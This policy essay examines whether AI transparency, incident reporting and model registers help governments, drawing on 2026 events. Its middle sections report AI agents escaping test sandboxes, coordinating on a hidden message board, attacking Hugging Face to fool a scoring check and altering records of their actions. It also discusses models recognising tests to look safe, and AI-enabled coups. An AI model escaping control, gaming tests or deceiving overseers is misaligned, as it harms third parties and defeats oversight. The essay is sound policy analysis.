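If a model would help attackers, notice before its release gives defenders time to repair their systems. Something close to this happened in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them. On 7 April, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that selected firms would get the unreleased model to prepare their defences. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and did not release the model to the public.

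Anthropic briefed senior American officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before any outside release, according to a company official cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The briefings included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing models. The exact dates of the briefings are not public. According to a second-hand account by the website NCT, which cites Axios, Anthropic had privately warned officials by 29 March.

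Officials can learn what a model can do from a briefing, but they need access to use it to look for flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April, citing sources, that CISA had no access, although more than 40 companies and organisations did. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the National Security Agency, which both spies on foreign networks and defends American ones, was using it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration. According to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), CISA received full access in June, about two months after the announcement, but the White House had still not told it clearly how to use the model.

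Those two months mattered because other developers were catching up. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models would take about six months to match the best models at finding bugs. On that estimate, CISA lacked the model for about a third of the time before open-weight models caught up.

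Other governments waited longer or learned less. Three weeks after the announcement, California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued the bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which dates the release to 14 April, a week later than press reports did. The European Commission pressed for access in the spring, and a spokesperson pointed out that the AI Office's enforcement powers would start in August, according to IAPP. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that around the end of May Anthropic told the Commission it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing. By September ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

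Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's roughly fifty partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

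Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of repairs odd and objected that the company released too few details for anyone to check. Anthropic had already said that releasing details would endanger users who had not yet installed the fixes.

The episode is good evidence that early notice helps companies that own their code and can pay engineers to fix it. It is weaker evidence that telling a government helps, because the companies got the model directly from Anthropic. Officials would matter more if a developer were less willing to hold a model back, or if the risk fell on people no company thinks to invite, such as the staff of a small water utility.

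The White House acted on what it knew, but may have slowed the repairs by doing so. It asked Anthropic not to widen access to the model, partly for fear that it would reach the wrong hands. According to Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Anthropic had apparently wanted to give access to more operators of critical infrastructure, who would have used the model for defence. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment and no thresholds for deciding when to do so.

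On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system of early government access to AI models (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, so 30 days would allow some repairs, though software makers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

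Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release. Ball puts CAISI's budget at less than $10 million. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal proposal to make such tests compulsory and found that developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing.

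In this scenario, disclosure is the useful instrument, ideally with access to the model. A published framework can commit the company to holding the model back while defenders work. A register would have added little in April, because Anthropic came forward and everyone knew how to reach the company.

### Rivals who cannot see each other

Two laboratories might both prefer to test carefully, yet both rush because neither knows what the other is doing. Suppose each laboratory's payoff is 3 if both spend two extra months on tests and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 2 and the careful one gets 0. A laboratory that thinks its rival will test with probability p expects 3p from testing and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from rushing, so testing is better only when p is above one half. Credible evidence that the rival is testing can therefore change the laboratory's decision without any change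 in the rules.

If beating a careful rival is worth 4 instead of 2, rushing brings an expected 1 + 3p, where p is the probability that the rival is careful. That is always more than the 3p from being careful, so each laboratory rushes even if it knows the other is being careful, and only a rule with penalties can stop them. Game theorists call the situation an assurance game when the payoff is 2 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is 4. The value of transparency between rivals depends largely on which game the companies are in.

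There is some evidence that AI companies are in an assurance game. Anthropic has promised a delay if its safety measures fall behind those of all comparable competitors, which it can judge only if it can see their measures. In a Lawfare interview recorded in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. However, endorsing a petition commits a company to little, and neither company slowed down as a result.

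Learning that a rival tests thoroughly can reassure a company, but learning that the rival is two months ahead might make it hurry. A published framework, with evidence that the rival follows it, is therefore more useful for reassurance than news about the rival's abilities. A confidential report to a ministry will not reassure a competitor unless officials can tell it something about the report. Illinois has moved towards making evidence of compliance public. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, and from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

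Between countries, the most useful instrument is a register of large training runs that both sides can check. The IDAIS Venice statement points out that globally trusted verification methods have let states make specific agreements before, despite political tensions. It calls for international funds for research into such methods, which would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Without such methods, an American official reading a Chinese declaration, or a Chinese official reading an American one, has little reason to raise p.

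### Gradual erosion of control

Control could also weaken over several years, with signs that people can see if they look. A company's AI systems might write most of its code, then choose its experiments, then review each other's work, until no employee could explain how the newest model was developed. One such sign is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly through AI.

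How fast AI would improve once research is automated is very uncertain. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Ball cautiously estimated that automated research would produce noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the other extreme, he described something like superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arriving within a few months to a couple of years of serious automation. Officials would need the same measurements repeatedly to tell these scenarios apart, because a single report would not show whether the pace was rising.

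Regular disclosure shows the trend, and a framework sets the point at which somebody has to decide what to do. A register of training runs would help less, because it would show how much compute a company used but not whether people or AI systems designed the experiments.

In Ball's cautious scenario, a company might finish up to three new models between the quarterly summaries of internal risks that it sends to California. Ball mainly objects that nobody checks whether companies follow their published plans. Like Gallagher, he uses accounting as an example to follow. He roughly estimates that listed companies pay auditors less than 0.1% of revenue, or at most $20 million a year for a company with sales of $20 billion.

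This scenario gives governments the most time, so information is most likely to help here, provided that someone has decided beforehand how to respond to a worrying trend.

### An emergency under way

If an AI agent were spreading through the computers of several hospitals, officials would need to know which model it used, who could shut it down and which data centres it was running in. They might also need to know what else would fail if the developer switched the model off. The Venice signatories suggested that developers or users report when AI becomes part of critical systems, which would help officials anticipate those failures.

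A registry is the right instrument here because it is compiled before the emergency and officials can consult it at once. To be useful at night, it would need working telephone numbers and the current locations of models. New York's filing, which lists three contacts for each company, comes closest, but no registration scheme now in force clearly records where models run. McKernon and colleagues propose two updates a year, which would also leave some entries months out of date.

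Smaller emergencies are already happening. In August 2026 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all, within a few weeks, disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Officials also need developers to tell them when an emergency begins. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the legal duty may be part of the reason.

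When officials know who holds a model, they can act quickly. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department revoked the order on 30 June, Digital Policy Alert records. Officials didn't need a register because a well-known company controlled both models. A register would help much more if the holder were an obscure start-up, or if several cloud companies ran copies under licence.

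### Agreement between people who fear different things

These scenarios appeal to people with very different views of AI. In October 2024 Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Ball published a proposal, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), available from the Foundation for American Innovation. They still disagreed about SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed a few weeks earlier.

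They proposed four measures. First, companies would announce when a model in development first reaches a major new ability, as defined in their own safety plans. The government's AI safety institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Second, companies would publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. Third, they would publish their arguments that the models will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary, but no regulator would have to approve those arguments. Fourth, whistleblowers would have legal protection. Under the first measure, Anthropic would have had to announce promptly and publicly that it had met its research threshold in November 2026, instead of leaving readers to find the news in a securities filing.

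People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe can still agree on disclosure. Those who doubt it expect the reports to contain little cause for alarm, which would weaken the case for strict laws, while those who fear it expect the reports to be alarming. Anthropic made a similar argument for its own transparency proposal in 2025, saying that because views on catastrophic risk differ, disclosure could show policymakers whether they need further rules. It also said the proposal would preserve companies' flexibility. Regardless of forecasts, Kokotajlo and Ball both worried that a badly informed public might end up with harmful laws or none, and that only a few companies and top officials might know about a very powerful system.

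But the agreement is mainly about informing the public. Ball has since argued that governments are the only legitimate bodies with a reason to keep software insecure, because their spies exploit flaws they find and keep secret. He fears that a regulator able to block releases on its own would hoard the best models and expose companies to political pressure. Someone with this view can support published frameworks and still oppose a confidential register that officials could turn into a licensing system.

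The two have also moved in different directions. Ball wants private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, to verify companies' safety claims. By May 2026 he was proposing a federal law that would combine this with California's and New York's transparency rules and replace the states' separate laws. He has interests relevant to this proposal, since he was already affiliated with groups that promote such verification. In June he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

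Kokotajlo lists loss of control first among the dangers, followed by concentration of power and a world war, and now wants to delay superintelligence. *AI 2040: Plan A*, his group's scenario for that delay, includes a fictional AI Transparency Act of 2027. In the Lawfare interview he said that the act "matters" but leaves the companies in a race. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China, with far more openness about AI research than any existing law requires. Ball and Kokotajlo both still favour transparency, but Ball thinks it is not worth much without verification, and Kokotajlo thinks that even verified transparency will not be enough.

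### Whether transparency is a low-regret measure

A low-regret measure is one that people would regret little, if at all, however events turn out. Bullock (2026) of LawAI puts reporting requirements, transparency rules and whistleblower protection first among steps that would increase security without significantly hindering innovation. Under LawAI's wider strategy, "radical optionality", governments would avoid strict regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, information sources and legal powers they might need later. The essay *Radical Optionality* argues that if a change as large as the Industrial Revolution may be near, almost anything that improves the odds even slightly is worth doing.

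The argument is strong on direct costs, since reporting costs large developers little. A legislature can also repeal a reporting rule more easily than it can undo a bad technical standard. This matters to people like Ball, who told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that his big concern was locking society into a "suboptimal dynamic". The argument is weaker for detailed confidential registers, because a government cannot undo a leak of trade secrets.

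The more serious risk is that lawmakers might pass a transparency law, consider the problem solved and drop stronger rules. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas SB 1047 would have banned some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board. Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute warns that transparency could become a ceiling unless the people who receive the information learn to check it.

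California's history does not show that the weaker law displaced the stronger one, because Newsom had already rejected SB 1047 and the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law at all. Legislators removed audit requirements from early drafts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Ball, who supports independent verification, thinks that was probably for the better because the drafts did not specify who would perform the audits or how auditors would qualify. Illinois enacted an audit requirement less than a year after SB 53 became law. That is one case, but it fits the view in a Brookings analysis that a state can begin with transparency and build evidence for later regulation.

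Substitution is a greater danger at the federal level, because Congress can stop the states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53, as Ball does, for including no systematic check on compliance. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode state laws, it would cancel the Illinois audits before they began. Ball's proposal would avoid this only if Congress passed both halves, and companies have more reason to resist the verification half.

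Kokotajlo expects superintelligence before 2030 if nothing slows the companies down. If he is right, a government that passes a transparency law in 2027 and then studies the reports for three years would act too late. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by writing the next step into the same law, for example by making audits or a delay automatic once a company reports crossing a stated threshold.

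## Scenarios that disclosure and registration cannot reach

Each of the six premises can fail independently, and any one failure is enough to make a report useless. Better rules could prevent some of these failures. Others would remain under any reporting rule, either because nobody has the information or because the people who receive it are the danger.

### Dangers the developer has not noticed

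A developer can only report what it has found, and models have become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers, which would lead its developer to underestimate the danger, and one that cheats may score higher than its skill deserves. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, cite a METR finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

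Suppose a developer runs 500 tests to see whether a model will try to copy itself, and it never does. If the model tried to do so one time in a hundred, the chance of 500 clean results would be under 1% (0.99^500), so the developer would have good reason to report that the model was safe. But if the model recognised 95% of the tests and behaved well in those, only about 25 tests could reveal the behaviour, and the chance of seeing nothing would be 78% (0.99^25). The developer would then honestly but wrongly report to officials that the model was safe.

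Officials could require developers to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and could run their own tests that the model has not encountered before. Both would help, but a capable model could distort the estimate. Reporting rules cannot reveal a danger that nobody can measure, so safety then depends on confining models well enough that a wrong test result does little harm.

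### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI learned late that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. It had been testing how well several models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents ran in closed environments without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around the barriers, left messages for one another on an internal system, and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, played a smaller part.

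METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the improvised message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not include the check, so the attack gained them nothing. A regulator who had known exactly how well these models could hack would still have had little reason to predict that they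 would attack a company to improve a test score.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By its own account, OpenAI received a security alert about its agents on 19 July, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and announced this on 21 July.

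California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

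That differs from OpenAI's published account, in which its own alert started the investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a third version, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that they had already been revoked, and so discovered that its agents were responsible. In all three versions, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents had carried it out.

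The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists earlier intrusions, including one at the Wikimedia Foundation, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

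No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

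OpenAI as a whole did not understand the danger, but some employees had seen warning signs. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. The people who repaired it did not know about the message board or understand the agents' messages, so they restarted the tests.

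A reporting rule might have helped here, because a legal duty gives a company a reason to gather scattered observations. If OpenAI had been required to report every case of a model under test reaching the internet without permission, the team that noticed one in late May would probably have had to tell a compliance officer, about six weeks before the attack. The officer might have asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar. But a company could treat such a duty as paperwork and keep testing.

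No state law clearly imposed such a duty. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet.

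They wrote in July, before METR and Redwood found that agents had altered records of their own actions. That finding strengthens the case that the deception condition was met. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Legislators could close much of this gap. Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on whether an event would change officials' understanding of the risks, and to cover safety or security failures even if nobody is hurt. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants to require firms to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Neither rule would help with an escape that nobody at the company had noticed, unless the law also required the company to watch for escapes.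 OpenAI's own proposal to California includes a duty to monitor models during training and testing, which addresses the cause of this failure more directly than a duty to report.

### Actors outside the rule

A secret state project, someone who has stolen model weights, or a developer abroad could have a dangerous model that does not appear on any register. A thief has no reason to declare the theft, and a government that hides a project from its rivals will not list it on a register they can read.

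Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it. Before the 1990s they mostly checked declared material at declared sites. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspectors had been broadly right about the declared material, but the main danger lay in the secret programme.

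The IAEA's members responded with an additional agreement, which the agency approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear activity and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. The agency also uses satellite images and intelligence from member states, so it no longer depends only on what a state declares.

An AI register could work similarly if inspectors had something to check it against. If a country had imported 500,000 advanced chips and declared data centres containing 300,000, inspectors could ask where the other 200,000 were. Large training runs also use a lot of electricity. For example, twenty thousand 700-watt chips need 14 megawatts before cooling. But a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look from outside like one that stores photographs, and training leaves nothing like the uranium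 particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. Inspectors would therefore have to rely more on chip sales records and access to data centres than on satellite images.

The nuclear comparison also shows that better inspection would not reach programmes a treaty exempts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. The United States and China, the countries most capable of a secret AI project, would have similar influence over the terms of any AI treaty. The EU's AI Act already excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A duty on companies would miss a project that a government runs itself. Legislators with security clearance could oversee such a project at home, but rival governments would need an inspection agreement with the country running it.

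Someone who steals a model's weights gets a trained model without training one, so no compute threshold applies to them. California's law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Arnold and Llerena want companies to have to report it even if nobody is hurt. With that change, officials could warn likely targets before the thief used the model. Preventing theft requires better security. Companies can promise that in a safety framework, but registering a model does not protect its weights.

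**Developers abroad.** A country can require foreign companies to register before selling to its residents, but an attacker could still download a model's weights free from another country. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open models, many developed overseas, were already available for anyone to download and alter. The Next Web reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI described open-source models, many of them Chinese, as only months behind the best closed ones. A better domestic rule would do little about these models. The developer's own government would have to adopt a similar rule, and the two governments would need a reason to share what they learned.

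### False, thin and late reports

A company that knows its agents have entered another firm's systems, and fears for its share price, might lie about it, although whistleblowers and fines make this risky. It could more safely file an accurate report with very little in it. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state's reporting form to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. A company could meet the third requirement by writing that "AI agents in a test gained access to another company's servers", which would not tell officials whether seven agents took part or 700.

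Arnold and Llerena say such a report would leave open how hard it was for the models to escape, how long the company took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, and whether any of the harm is continuing. They want agencies to have the power to write more detailed rules and to investigate, because officials often don't know which details matter until after a serious event. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent events, so that a company would not suffer for looking hard for its own failures.

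Outside investigators can also give an incomplete account if the company sets their terms. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. This left out the late May warnings and the week in which OpenAI discovered what had happened. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and responded. Their account of the agents' behaviour is detailed, but outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI for what managers knew and when. California subpoenaed OpenAI for more information and alleges that the company mostly sent back blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

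A law could give independent investigators the right to the company's records without letting the company choose which weeks they cover. That would make a misleading report harder to sustain, but the report would not arrive any sooner.

An attack can end before the developer has to report it. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint, and The Next Web reports that agents did much of the damage in 13 hours. If the law had applied and the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on 4 August, about three weeks after the attack ended.

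Legislators could shorten the reporting period. SB 53 already sets a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would distract people from containing the harm. But any such deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident, and even an immediate call would leave officials a few hours to find the right person and decide what to do. Reporting is too slow for harm this fast. Companies need systems that stop agents automatically, and potential victims need defences that work without a warning, as Hugging Face's did in this attack.

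A late report can still help prevent the next attack. After OpenAI's announcement, other companies could check whether their agents were using similar methods. Several soon found problems, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

### Officials who cannot read the report

If OpenAI had sent all 70,000 messages from the agents' board to an emergency office, one official spending 30 seconds on each would have needed nearly 15 weeks of full-time work to read them. The messages would have meant little to someone who did not know how the test worked, and the official would still have had to decide whether the agents were likely to do it again.

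California has begun to seek help from outside the government through two bills that Governor Newsom has signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, which would not record the systems themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, concludes that the state still needs to get better at evaluating AI and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

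Arnold and Llerena note that some states also have laws restricting their own sharing of companies' assessments of internal use. An office with no AI specialists might therefore hold evidence of a new danger that it could not send to a federal testing centre. Legislators could fix this by allowing confidential sharing between agencies. When no agency can understand a report, the problem is mainly a lack of staff and money.

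### Officials who cannot act

Suppose a company truthfully tells both California and the European Commission that its next model often tries to evade monitoring, and that it will release the model in two weeks. Its published framework allows the release. In California, the company has followed its framework, and SB 53 gives no official the power to block the release. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction under general law, as in the OpenAI case, but that lawsuit came four months after the attack.

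The Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model once it went on the European market, but its powers are much weaker for a model that a company uses only for its own research. The Next Web points out that Europe's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack never was. The Commission might therefore never hear of an internal model that caused harm. It may have a better claim to information about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. California requires summaries of the risks of internal use but cannot order a company to stop it.

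Two days after California sued OpenAI, the state published recommendations for stronger powers, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The legislature has not yet made these recommendations law.

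SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to have a kill switch and undergo annual outside audits. Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which is plausible because the audits might have found the weak monitoring. But OpenAI let tests continue after its own alert, and an annual audit could easily have missed agents that were reaching the internet for a few weeks.

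The recommendations would close most of the legal gap in the example by giving officials more power to act on the information they receive. An official would still need the will to use that power against one of the state's most valuable companies, on evidence that specialists might dispute. Public disclosure can create pressure to act that a confidential report does not, because voters can ask why nobody acted.

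### Harm that officials can no longer prevent

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that has passed every test, and three weeks later a researcher finds that a little further training lets the model guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The company reports this the same evening, and officials order the model's withdrawal the next morning. The large hosting platforms comply, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can still use it, including the few people who would want it for an attack.

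A rule requiring review before publication, like the one Chinese scholars have proposed for the most capable open-weight models, would give officials a chance to act in time, but it would have failed in this example because the dangerous ability appeared only after someone altered the model. Reviewers could try the alteration themselves, but they cannot try everything that thousands of users will. Any government that permits open publication accepts some risk of harm that later reports cannot undo.

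The researcher's finding would still be useful after publication. Hospitals could prepare to recognise the disease, and companies that make DNA to order could look for suspicious requests. These measures would reduce deaths without taking the model away from anyone. They depend on the information reaching health authorities as well as AI regulators.

Acting against one developer may also fail to prevent the harm if another is close behind. If a government stops a company from releasing a model that finds software flaws, and a competitor in another country releases an equivalent two months later, the government has gained two months. That delay is useful mainly if people use it to repair software.

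### Governments that would misuse the information

Even if all six premises hold, the report could still make things worse, because a government could use it to seize or keep power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. People trying to seize power have historically needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might no longer need them.

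"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other institutions later use, so that an army might rely for years on software that secretly serves one person. A small group could also gain exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The people seizing power might be heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies.

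A president planning to stay in office illegally could use a confidential report on the country's strongest models to choose which one to seize. The report would show which company had the best hacking model and how well the company protected it. Clearer reports, more skilled officials and stronger powers to take control of a model would all make the plan easier, although each would also make the government better at preventing accidents and misuse.

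Davidson and colleagues want developers to share more about what their models can do, the rules the models follow and how the company uses its computers. If this information were kept from officials, only a company's leaders would know what its systems could do, and those leaders could also try to seize power. Davidson and colleagues also want several independent groups to have access to powerful systems, and rules to ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

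Rules can therefore reduce this danger by changing who receives the information. A government might send confidential reports to a legislative committee that includes the opposition, as well as to a ministry, and publish whatever it safely can. The committee could then notice if officials started asking companies for access they did not need. To limit leaks, the reports would have to omit some technical detail.

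A published safety framework gives a president no information that the public lacks, and a register of company names and contacts adds little. A file describing where a company keeps its model weights and how it guards them would be much more useful to someone planning to take the weights. Emergency planners want some of this information because they also want to be able to reach a model quickly.

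None of these arrangements would work in a country where one person or party controls the legislature, the courts and the press, because no recipient there is independent. Confidential disclosure there would strengthen the people it ought to restrain. Citizens might be safer if the government knew less, although they would have less protection from the companies.

### Harm without a single source

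In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that would produce no alarming report. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of this work, institutions would have less reason to consider what people wanted, and people would have less power to make them do so.

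This scenario could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone. A bank might let AI decide who gets loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and competitors would follow to keep up. Newspapers might use AI to write most articles, and ministries might use it to draft laws that busy legislators approve. Each decision could be sensible and even popular. The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that earned more by employing fewer people could spend more on influencing politicians, who would depend less on workers' taxes. Media produced by AI could make the result seem normal.

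Harm could come from the number of decisions people hand over to AI systems rather than from any one model's abilities. This could happen even if every developer published a good safety framework and kept to it, officials registered every model, and tests correctly showed that no model would help make a weapon or escape its developer's control. Many of the systems involved might be too weak to reach any threshold, and each entry in the register would look harmless by itself.

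People who doubt the scenario argue that humans would still own the companies and could vote for different policies, and that AI systems that served their users faithfully would warn them if they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry that anyone who acted on the warning would be at a competitive disadvantage. A company that kept more people in charge would have higher costs, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Much therefore depends on whether people can agree to limit the handover to AI while they can still enforce the agreement.

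A different kind of information would help officials notice the trend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the economy's income that goes to AI, as distinct from human labour and ordinary capital, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Statistical offices would have to collect most of these figures from banks, employers and public agencies, although developers could add totals showing which kinds of work their customers hand over to AI. If the figures rose, withdrawing a model would not reverse the trend. Legislators would have to decide which decisions to reserve for people, and then persuade other countries to do the same.
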